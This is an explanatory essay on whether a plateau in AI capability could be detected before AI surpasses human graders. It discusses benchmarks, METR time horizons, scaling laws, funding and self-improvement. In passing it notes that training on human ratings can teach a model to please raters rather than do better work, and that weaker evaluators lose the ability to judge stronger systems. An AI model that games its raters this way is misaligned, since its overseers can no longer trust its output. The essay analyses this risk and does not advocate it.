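# Whether an AI capability plateau can be recognised before systems surpass human judgement

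## What a capability plateau is and how capability is measured

An AI capability plateau is a lasting stop, or near stop, in the growth of what the best AI systems can do. AI research has stalled before, in periods now called AI winters. Whether it will stall again affects how much companies invest and how urgently governments regulate. Leicht (2024) warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a period without visible progress would make policymakers complacent and might end abruptly. Since then, as AI systems have taken on harder work, fewer people have been able to grade it. If the systems surpass their graders' judgement, people could miss a plateau or announce one that had not happened.

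Suppose a chart tracks, month by month, the best result any AI system has achieved on some measure. The line climbs for three years, then stays flat for six months. Has AI stopped improving?

If a system's test scores stay flat for six months, its capability may have stopped growing, permanently or nearly so, which would be a plateau. Growth may instead have slowed temporarily, which looks exactly like a plateau until growth picks up again. Or the scores may have reached a ceiling, the highest value a quantity can reach. That would be a plateau only if the ceiling were the system's own rather than the test's. A test of a hundred questions allows at most a hundred right answers, and a system that gets them all may be improving as fast as ever at everything else.

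### Five lines that can go flat

Charts of AI progress plot several different quantities, and people readily mistake five of them for capability itself.

One thing to measure is the inputs, which are compute (the processing power used to build and run a model), data and money. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how coding agents have changed its own research, separates these inputs from the research process and from the outputs, meaning better models. The separation is useful because a budget can stop growing while researchers learn to get more out of it. Flat inputs are therefore a reason to expect slower growth in capability, but they don't establish a plateau.

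Capability can keep rising while the gain per unit of input shrinks. Leicht wrote in 2024, roughly, that steady gains in capability required increasingly expensive computing power. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds ten points to some score. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds ten points, and so does going from 512 to 1,024, which takes 512 times as much additional compute. The return on each added unit falls steeply, but developers still gain ten points a year as long as they can double their compute every year.

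Test scores can flatten even while AI capability is still improving. A test is saturated once the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) tend to saturate within one to three years. Because saturation is normal, a flat line near the top of the scale is less informative than one halfway up, which saturation does not explain.

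Users may not notice when models improve. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes got decent ones two years ago and is unlikely to notice the improvement since. People with demanding work may also see no change, because their work is still too hard for the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. A manager who checks only whether a model can take over a job may conclude that it can't at each new release, however much the scores have changed.

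The fifth line is the pace of public releases. A company can finish a model but withhold it for reasons of safety, cost or competition. The public chart then flattens while the company's internal one keeps rising.

If the gain in capability per unit of input falls to zero, capability has stopped growing, at least by that route. Scores that stall on many tests at once are also good evidence of a plateau, provided each test leaves room for higher scores and the newest models have been tested. Flat spending, unimpressed users and few new releases are all compatible with rapid progress.

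A real example comes from figures OpenAI published in late 2026 for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The figures describe models after pretraining, the long opening phase in which a model learns by predicting text, and before any later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the measure improved a lot. Anyone watching only this measure in 2025 could have wrongly declared a plateau. The lull was temporary, and OpenAI had meanwhile improved its models through post-training and by developing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact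 of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

### Foreseeing a plateau, confirming it, showing that it lasts

"Identifying" a plateau can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

Foreseeing a plateau means predicting it while growth continues. The prediction has to rest either on a reason why growth must end, such as a shortage of data or money, or on the shape of the curve so far.

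Confirming a plateau means establishing, after the fact, that growth has stopped. The difficulty is mostly precision. The best-known chart of AI progress, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots the length of task that the best models can complete. That length has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, six months of normal growth would multiply it by about 2.8. To confirm a six-month stop, a measure would therefore have to be precise enough to reliably tell a four-hour task length from an eleven-hour one.

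It is harder to show that the plateau will last. However long the flat line, this also requires knowing the cause and having reason to think it will persist. Leicht considered two possible causes. Investors might withdraw if profits fail to appear, or the current technical approach might prove unsuited to important tasks, forcing the industry to change course. He expected the stall to be temporary in either case, so it would be a lull as the term is used here, although he called it a plateau. He reasoned that computing power would get cheaper, and energy supply and talent would build up, even while AI stood still. Eventually these resources would make progress affordable again, and growth might then be faster than before.

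### Who is outside, and outside what

A plateau might be obvious to insiders but not to outsiders, and there are two ways to be an outsider.

An observer outside the laboratory sees only released models and published data. METR recently investigated, with deep access, how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi uses the result to argue that public models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace of progress and a single jump, but that this account no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart.

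Evaluators may also be less capable than the system they are judging, and access to the system does not solve this. A laboratory's own researcher can see every unreleased model and still be unable to tell which of two has the deeper idea. A leading mathematician with no access to the models may be able to judge a proof, but only if someone shows it to her.

Human judgement falls behind in two stages. First, the system becomes better at the task than the assessor, the person who grades its work, but the assessor can still recognise quality, just as most readers can recognise a good novel they could not have written. Later, the assessor can no longer tell better work from worse, and does no better than chance at picking the stronger of two systems' answers, even when one is much stronger. The assessor's grades then stay flat, like scores on a saturated test, whether the systems have stopped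 improving or are improving faster than ever.

Some tasks at least partly avoid this. The result of a verifiable task can be checked by a fixed procedure, such as a program test or a formal proof checker, which works just as well on an answer that no human could have produced. A judgement task, such as choosing a research question, can be graded only by informed opinion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, covered both kinds of task. People were still ahead on the judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For those two kinds of work, human judgement had not yet reached even the earlier stage.

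### The S-curve

Much of the argument about plateaus turns on one shape. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then slows towards a ceiling. Take a quantity with a ceiling of 100 that starts at 1 and, to begin with, nearly doubles at every step. Rounded, it runs

1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91, 95, 98.

The opening figures look like plain doubling. The steps grow until the quantity passes 50, then shrink. The change happens at the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. Growth is fastest there, and the step from 56 to 72 adds more than the first four steps combined. Someone living through it would not feel a slowdown. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 would have begun with almost the same figures.

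### The time horizon

The two measures that come up most often in this debate also use S-curves, but these relate success to difficulty rather than to time.

METR's measure, the time horizon, expresses a system's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which a model has a 50% success rate. METR starts from a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The version introduced in early 2026 has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task while being timed, typically collecting about four attempts per task, and uses the geometric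 mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts the same tasks, with software tools at its disposal, six times each. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, which is 2^(α/β).

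A hypothetical model has even odds of success on a four-hour task, and its odds halve whenever the task doubles in length. It will then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour, so a horizon figure means very little without its success rate.

The name can also mislead, because the hours measure how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the system works alone for two hours; when it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors describes the figure as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace at a 50% success rate, and adds that many people overstate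 its precision. The hours are based on how long a newcomer would take, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at around a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

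GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks, so its 50% horizon is best given as 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rough reading from the chart of about 4 hours for the same model at 80% success. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and Newsroom America reports that it shows some capabilities still growing exponentially.

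### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines results from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI) into a single score for each model. It exists largely because single benchmarks saturate. A test that separated the models of 2023 does not separate those of 2026, and the newer tests were far too hard for the older models.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale and estimates both at once. The further a model's capability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the closer its expected score is to the maximum, following an S-curve that is steeper for some benchmarks than for others. Benchmarks can be compared through models that were tested on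 more than one of them. If one model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another on the medium one and a hard one, their results on the medium benchmark link the easy benchmark to the hard one.

The resulting score has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. According to Nguyen and Fithian, not tying the score to anything outside the benchmarks, such as human time, lets Epoch combine many of them but makes the score harder to interpret.

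Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI score of 166 on Epoch's site in the second week of November 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A week later, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra corresponds to a little over three doublings, or roughly a ninefold increase in task length. The rule is approximate and drawn from the models that METR had measured.

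### Three positions

People disagree about where these lines go next. Some expect progress to level off soon because scaling (making models better by adding compute and data) is hitting its limits. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Stanford University's long-running study of AI as taking this view. Others expect AI to speed up AI research and carry systems past human level before progress levels off, which thezvi regards as the likely course unless someone stops it or a bottleneck appears. Still others hold that nobody can yet know which view is right, because present measures cannot distinguish a plateau from a lull, the ceiling of a test, or progress that people can no longer judge.

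## The case that progress will soon level off

The most prominent recent source for this view is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands. Its third report, by twelve people under the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits more compute and data with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that this approach "is running into data and compute constraints". Developers are therefore turning to reasoning and inference-time compute, the processing a model does while it works on a question rather than during training. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel's reasons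 are that developers are running out of fresh, good-quality data and that the computing power behind a frontier model has become too expensive. The panel expects progress over the coming years to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

That is a narrower claim than Constantin's headline suggests. The panel thinks one way of making progress is running out and names the alternatives it expects developers to use. It also writes that, if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. Earlier in 2026, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from the institute that houses AI100, had opened its findings with the words "AI capability is not plateauing". The two documents are compatible, because the panel was writing about an input and the Index about results. To argue from a shortage of inputs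 to a plateau, one also has to show that the substitutes will fail. The arguments below try to do that, some better than others.

### Each gain costs a multiple of the last

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, another name for the log-perplexity that OpenAI now publishes. Loss fell as a small power of the compute spent on training:

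L = k × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4% (a factor of 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966), however much compute the developer was already using.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. Cutting the loss by a tenth takes about 8.2 times the compute, which costs $820 million at constant prices. A second cut of a tenth raises the cost to $6.8 billion, and a third cut of a tenth raises it to about $56 billion. Halving the loss would take 2^20 (roughly a million) times the original compute.

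Toby Ord builds on that last figure in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He argues that a method that needs a million times the resources to halve its error scales very badly, even though people took the regularity of the scaling laws as good news. He later argued that training by reward, which developers turned to next, scales even worse. That left inference as the only form of compute still worth scaling. Its drawback is that someone has to pay for longer thinking every time a user asks a question, whereas a developer pays for a training run only once.

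The arithmetic is sound, but the law predicts loss, not the abilities people pay for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. The difference is only 8%, yet he describes GPT-3.5 as capable of fluent conversation and GPT-4 as able to reason productively in steps. He writes that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. A small, expensive fall in loss can therefore be worth a great deal. But Pachocki also stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, so the next 8% might bring much less.

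The law also assumes a fixed method, but methods improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Cutting loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the old rate and eight or nine months at the new one. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. If so, the compute needed for each cut in loss has been falling, and Ord's multiples overstate how much developers will need.

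### Who pays

If each gain needs a multiple of the compute, budgets have to keep multiplying too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count after first-quarter results. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4.0 trillion in 2029. The last figure is more than a tenth of the annual output of the United States.

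On the crude assumption that everything these companies buy lasts five years, in 2029 they would have to write off a fifth of what they had bought since 2025, or about $1.7 trillion, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. That is about fifty times the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026, and roughly a tenth of what all American employers now spend on pay and benefits. Not all of the capital spending is for AI, and buildings outlast chips, so AI would not have to cover the full amount. Even so, for the companies to afford this spending, AI would have to take over paid work on the scale of a large sector of the economy within three years, or lenders would have to believe that it was about to.

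Világgazdaság, a Hungarian business daily, reports in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) that companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The giant cloud and data-centre companies accounted for $279 billion of it, over two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025. Lenders have become choosier, and over three months the credit-risk premium rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. The newspaper also cites a report that OpenAI may burn through $45 billion this year, some 80% more than it had forecast. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" after finding no sign of its economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

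People have raised this alarm before. When Leicht wrote in August 2024, funders were already asking whether AI was profitable, and he saw money moving from raising capability to making existing systems cheaper. The following year, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026). Their investment in 2025 doesn't show that they will fund nearly ten times as much capital spending in 2029, and growth of 77% a year has to end eventually. But that would only slow the growth of one input. Companies that spent a steady $725 billion a year would still add a great deal of computing power every year, on chips that keep getting better.

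The financial argument is also partly circular, because funding depends on whether progress continues. Investors will probably keep paying if the systems keep improving in ways that customers will pay for, and stop if they don't. A few disappointing months could therefore turn into a much longer stall, because the money for the next attempt would disappear. This is a good reason to expect a slowdown to get worse once it has begun, but a weaker reason to expect one to begin.

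### Running out of text

Compute is only useful for pretraining if there is text to train on. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how the two combine in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is a minimum that neither a larger model nor more text can lower. If D stops growing, the last term stays fixed and a larger model can shrink only the middle one. The gains from enlarging the model then shrink towards zero, however much the developer spends. Of the mechanisms in this debate, this comes closest to a true limit, although it applies to only one kind of training.

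Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that usable public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. On those figures, developers could double the amount of training text about three more times. They can also train on the same text repeatedly, but the model learns less from each pass.

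The usual reply is that models can write their own training material. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models stop reflecting the original data, starting with its rarer parts. Other researchers found that the damage largely disappears if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. Developers can also check what a model writes and keep only what passes, so synthetic data is most useful for mathematics and code, where answers are easier to check.

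OpenAI's figures are strong evidence against a plateau in pretraining as a whole, but they provide little evidence about whether text on subjects other than code is running short. They show loss falling faster than ever in the year when, by the earliest estimate, the text might have run out. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare support from a closed laboratory for the claim in his title. But Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI took its test material from its own codebase. Synthetic data works best for code, so a model could get much better at predicting code without its developer having found any new source of good prose, history or legal argument.

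(Some people make a further claim, that models trained on human writing cannot rise above the level of the humans who wrote it. That doesn't follow from a shortage of text.)

### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, needs far less human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. With a reliable checker, this can continue as long as the developer can find problems of suitable difficulty.

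Judgement tasks have no such checker. Developers can substitute human ratings, or a second model trained to imitate them, but the model being trained then learns to produce whatever raters like, which is not always the better work. If most progress from now on comes from training on rewards, performance should keep improving on verifiable tasks but level off on judgement tasks.

Some recent evidence suggests that progress is uneven. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The same issue describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, thezvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2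 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. The Decoder reports a similar division in the workplace, where the AI Index records productivity gains of 14 to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or even negative effects on tasks that require more judgement. METR's staff likewise found no use for the evaluations that models had designed for them.

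This pattern has exceptions, however. The AI Index also found that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, although clock readings are very easy to check. Marketing requires a lot of judgement, yet the Index reports productivity gains there of up to 72%. Something other than the availability of a checker must explain part of the unevenness. Performance on judgement tasks could also lag behind and still be improving. Showing that it is levelling off would require testing successive models on the same tasks over several years, and most of the evidence here consists of single measurements. Pretraining could also improve performance on these tasks without any reward, since a model that predicts text better has presumably learned more of what the writers knew.

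### Something missing from the method

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, think language models lack something that scaling can't supply, even with unlimited money and data. LeCun thinks they lack a model of how the physical world behaves, which a system could use to predict the results of its actions and to plan. Marcus thinks neural networks can't reason reliably unless they are combined with explicit symbols and rules, like those in algebra or computer programs.

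Neither man has changed his mind. In September 2026, LeCun still held that large language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. The same month, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported.

It is hard to turn this argument into a forecast of a plateau. A system can lack a model of the physical world and still keep improving at mathematics, programming and law. Today's leading systems are also no longer pure language models, since developers train them by reward and give them code interpreters and other tools. Marcus has said such additions vindicate his own approach. He may be right, but in that case developers are already adding what he said was missing, and his argument gives no reason to expect the hybrid systems to stall. LeCun's version is easier to test, because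 it implies that systems will stay poor at acting in unfamiliar physical surroundings. If they do, capability will level off in that area but may keep rising in others.

### Stopping on purpose

Progress could also stop because people decide to stop it. Anthropic has postponed the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to Világgazdaság. OpenAI has paused training runs and withheld a finished model. Constantin reports that voters in the American elections of November 2026 rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

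*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, describes a proposal by Pachocki for developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. A framework for further limits would eventually follow. If every leading developer complied, the capability curve would flatten at a value chosen in advance.

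Such a stop would be temporary by design, since the developers would intend to resume once they met the milestone. It could still last a long time. Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring, even with AI's help, will advance fast enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining. But an agreement would bind only its signatories, so other developers could continue. Withholding a release is different, because the company still has the model with its capability intact.

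Világgazdaság suggests that shareholders might like a slowdown. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying customers. The rest went on other uses, including training, research and free users. A company that trained less could look much more profitable, at least until a competitor released something better. If lenders became stricter, financial pressure as well as safety concerns would favour slowing down.

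### Earlier reports of a wall

People have announced the levelling off several times already. Three of these announcements are old enough to check against the twelve months that followed.

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He pointed out that language models at the time produced confident-sounding falsehoods and failed simple tests of comprehension. He added that the scaling laws described how well models predicted words, which is different from understanding them, and that the trend might not continue. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The article failed badly as a forecast that progress was about to stall. Marcus could fairly reply that GPT-4 still produced fabrications, and that unreliability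 had been his main complaint.

The claims of November 2024 had better evidence. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it was not reliably better at programming. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, charged thirty times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer platform within months.

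OpenAI's own loss figures, almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, later bore out much of this. GPT-4.5 did reach a lower loss, so scaling had worked more or less as the law predicts. It simply cost too much. (The flat stretch may be somewhat exaggerated. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph does not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which would hide some of the improvement.)

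Yet anyone who concluded in November 2024 that AI as a whole was levelling off would have been wrong within months. OpenAI had already previewed its first reasoning model that September, and by August 2025 METR's 50% time horizon had grown from GPT-4's few minutes to more than two hours. Progress had moved from pretraining to the later stages of training, and people had mistaken a claim about pretraining for a claim about all of training.

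GPT-5 renewed the debate when it disappointed many users, who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to the Slovak news site interez, Marcus told The New Yorker that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones, although the newer models did far better on benchmarks. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh thought GPT-5 might mark a turning point, after which developers would stop building ever more complex models.

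Over the following twelve months, nearly every published measure rose. METR's 50% time horizon went from between two and four hours for GPT-5, depending on the version of the task collection, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Pretraining, which had looked exhausted, began to improve about seven times as fast as before in February 2026. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The AI Index reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, though some of that rise came before GPT-5. The rise should also be discounted somewhat, because an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

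Marcus's remark, however, was about usefulness to companies, and the evidence on that supports him more. The AI Index found that fewer than 10% of businesses were using AI agents in nearly every department, and the AI100 panel still could not find the returns in November 2026. He was wrong if he meant that the systems had stopped improving, but he may have been right that most companies had not yet found much use for the improvement.

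Three failed predictions are a poor basis for a general rule. Anyone who predicts the end of a trend too early will be wrong several times before being right, and those errors are little help in estimating when the trend will end. In 2024 and 2025 the sceptics had real evidence that one method was reaching its limits, but their predictions failed because developers turned to another method or improved the old one. A stronger case would need to identify a constraint that applies to all the methods at once. A shortage of text doesn't qualify, because reward training needs little of it, and a shortage of reliable checkers doesn't hold back pretraining. Money comes closest, since larger training runs, more reward training and longer reasoning all draw on the same budgets.

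## The case that systems will pass human level before progress levels off

Shortages of money, training text and reliable ways to check AI's work may stop progress, but they have little to do with how well people perform. Lenders could stop lending while the best systems are still worse than a competent engineer, or long after the systems have surpassed every engineer. People who expect AI to pass human level can therefore accept that a plateau is coming while denying that it has to come at or below the level of the best people. They also point out that AI now does some of the research that improves AI, which could carry progress a long way before it slows.

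### Learning from people

One argument does tie the systems' ceiling to human ability. In pretraining, a model's loss is lowest when its predictions match how people write. A perfect predictor of amateur chess games, for example, would predict the blunders along with the good moves. More compute and data bring the model closer to the people who wrote its training text, but pretraining never rewards it for doing better than they did. Because a user can ask for work in the style of the best writers, the model might match them in every field at once, which no person can do. On this argument, it would then stop improving.

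One reply is that people make different mistakes. Suppose that in every chess position 60% of players find the best move and the others are split among several bad ones. A model that predicts these players well gives the best move a probability of 60%. If it always plays its most probable move, it plays the best move every time, although none of the players did.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that a model can outperform the people whose data it learns from. They trained a model on online chess games by players rated up to 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 when they made it favour its most probable moves. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them. The method removes only the mistakes that people make independently. If most players misjudge the same kind of position, the most probable move is wrong and the model repeats the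 error. Experts in one field often share teachers, journals and fashions, and so may make the same mistakes, which makes the chess result fairly weak evidence that models can surpass them on judgement tasks.

### Chess and Go

Games provide the longest record of machines surpassing people. In 1967 Richard Greenblatt's chess program Mac Hack played in tournaments at roughly the level of a club amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later, in 1997. Go programs progressed faster. In 2008 MoGo beat a professional, but only with a head start of nine stones. Eight years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, on even terms.

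Programs in both games kept improving after they beat the champions. The best human players are one point on the scale of skill, and the programmers' methods worked as well above that point as below it.

DeepMind also compared learning from people with learning from results. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues trained one network on online games by strong human players, mostly amateurs, and another only on games against itself, rewarded only for winning. The first network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second beat it within a day of training. After three days, the second also beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, by 100 games to none.

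AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. That figure is a little misleading, because DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips. The full chess run lasted nine hours and generated 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

The games are good evidence against a barrier at human level. They are weaker evidence that AI as a whole will get past it, because funding could run out halfway through a range that takes thirty years to cross. In mathematics, however, the crossing was much faster. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an essay from November 2026, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium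 Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize.

### Rewards that need no human example

Models improved so quickly at mathematics partly because proof checkers can supply the reward for training. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a model can keep learning from problems that no person has solved. If the proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are correct, the models that produced them cannot have copied them from a human author, and in mathematics, at least, the best human work did not limit what models could achieve.

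Naam doubts that self-improvement will run away, but he expects superhuman systems wherever machines can generate unlimited training data and check the results in software, without waiting for people or the physical world. He lists chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming. He does not expect this to carry over automatically to judgement in other areas, because even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do and still struggle to learn reliably from experience.

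On judgement tasks, training on human ratings can make a model somewhat better than the raters, because people can often recognise when work is better than their own. Once they no longer can, further training only makes the model better at pleasing them. This is a plausible reason for progress to level off not far above human level, and probably the best remaining version of the human-data argument.

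Some judgements can eventually be checked against results. A laboratory that chooses a research question will know within months whether it led anywhere, and in principle a model could learn from that result. But no laboratory has 44 million completed research projects to train a model on. Even so, there are signs that models are improving at these judgements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the model does not appear to be limited to the level of the people it learned from.

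The human brain is another reason to think judgement can be learned without millions of examples. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, treats it as proof that modest resources are enough. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. The instructions for building the brain fit into a genome, so the learning method they encode must take up much less than 100 megabytes. Developers can already match the brain's compute and, for most tasks, its data, but they have yet to find a learning method as good.

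No one knows how hard such a method will be to find. Erdil assumes that the search will take somewhere between the total compute developers had already used and 10^45 operations, an upper bound on what evolution could have used, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the method by then is about 20%, which he halves to 10% because the model may be wrong. He thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse method with more compute. His argument shows that a machine can have human-level judgement, but not that developers will build one before their budgets stop growing.

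### When AI improves AI

Progress could also speed up if AI systems do AI research, because better systems would do more research, which would lead to better systems. So far they do only part of it. According to OpenAI figures cited by Naam, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on its own research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none entirely alone. Even this partial help seems to matter, since METR guesses that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

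Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if systems took over all of the research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Its model is simple. Let A be the level of AI software, E the total research effort so far, and r a number that describes how well research pays off:

A = k × E^r, where effort per month is proportional to A

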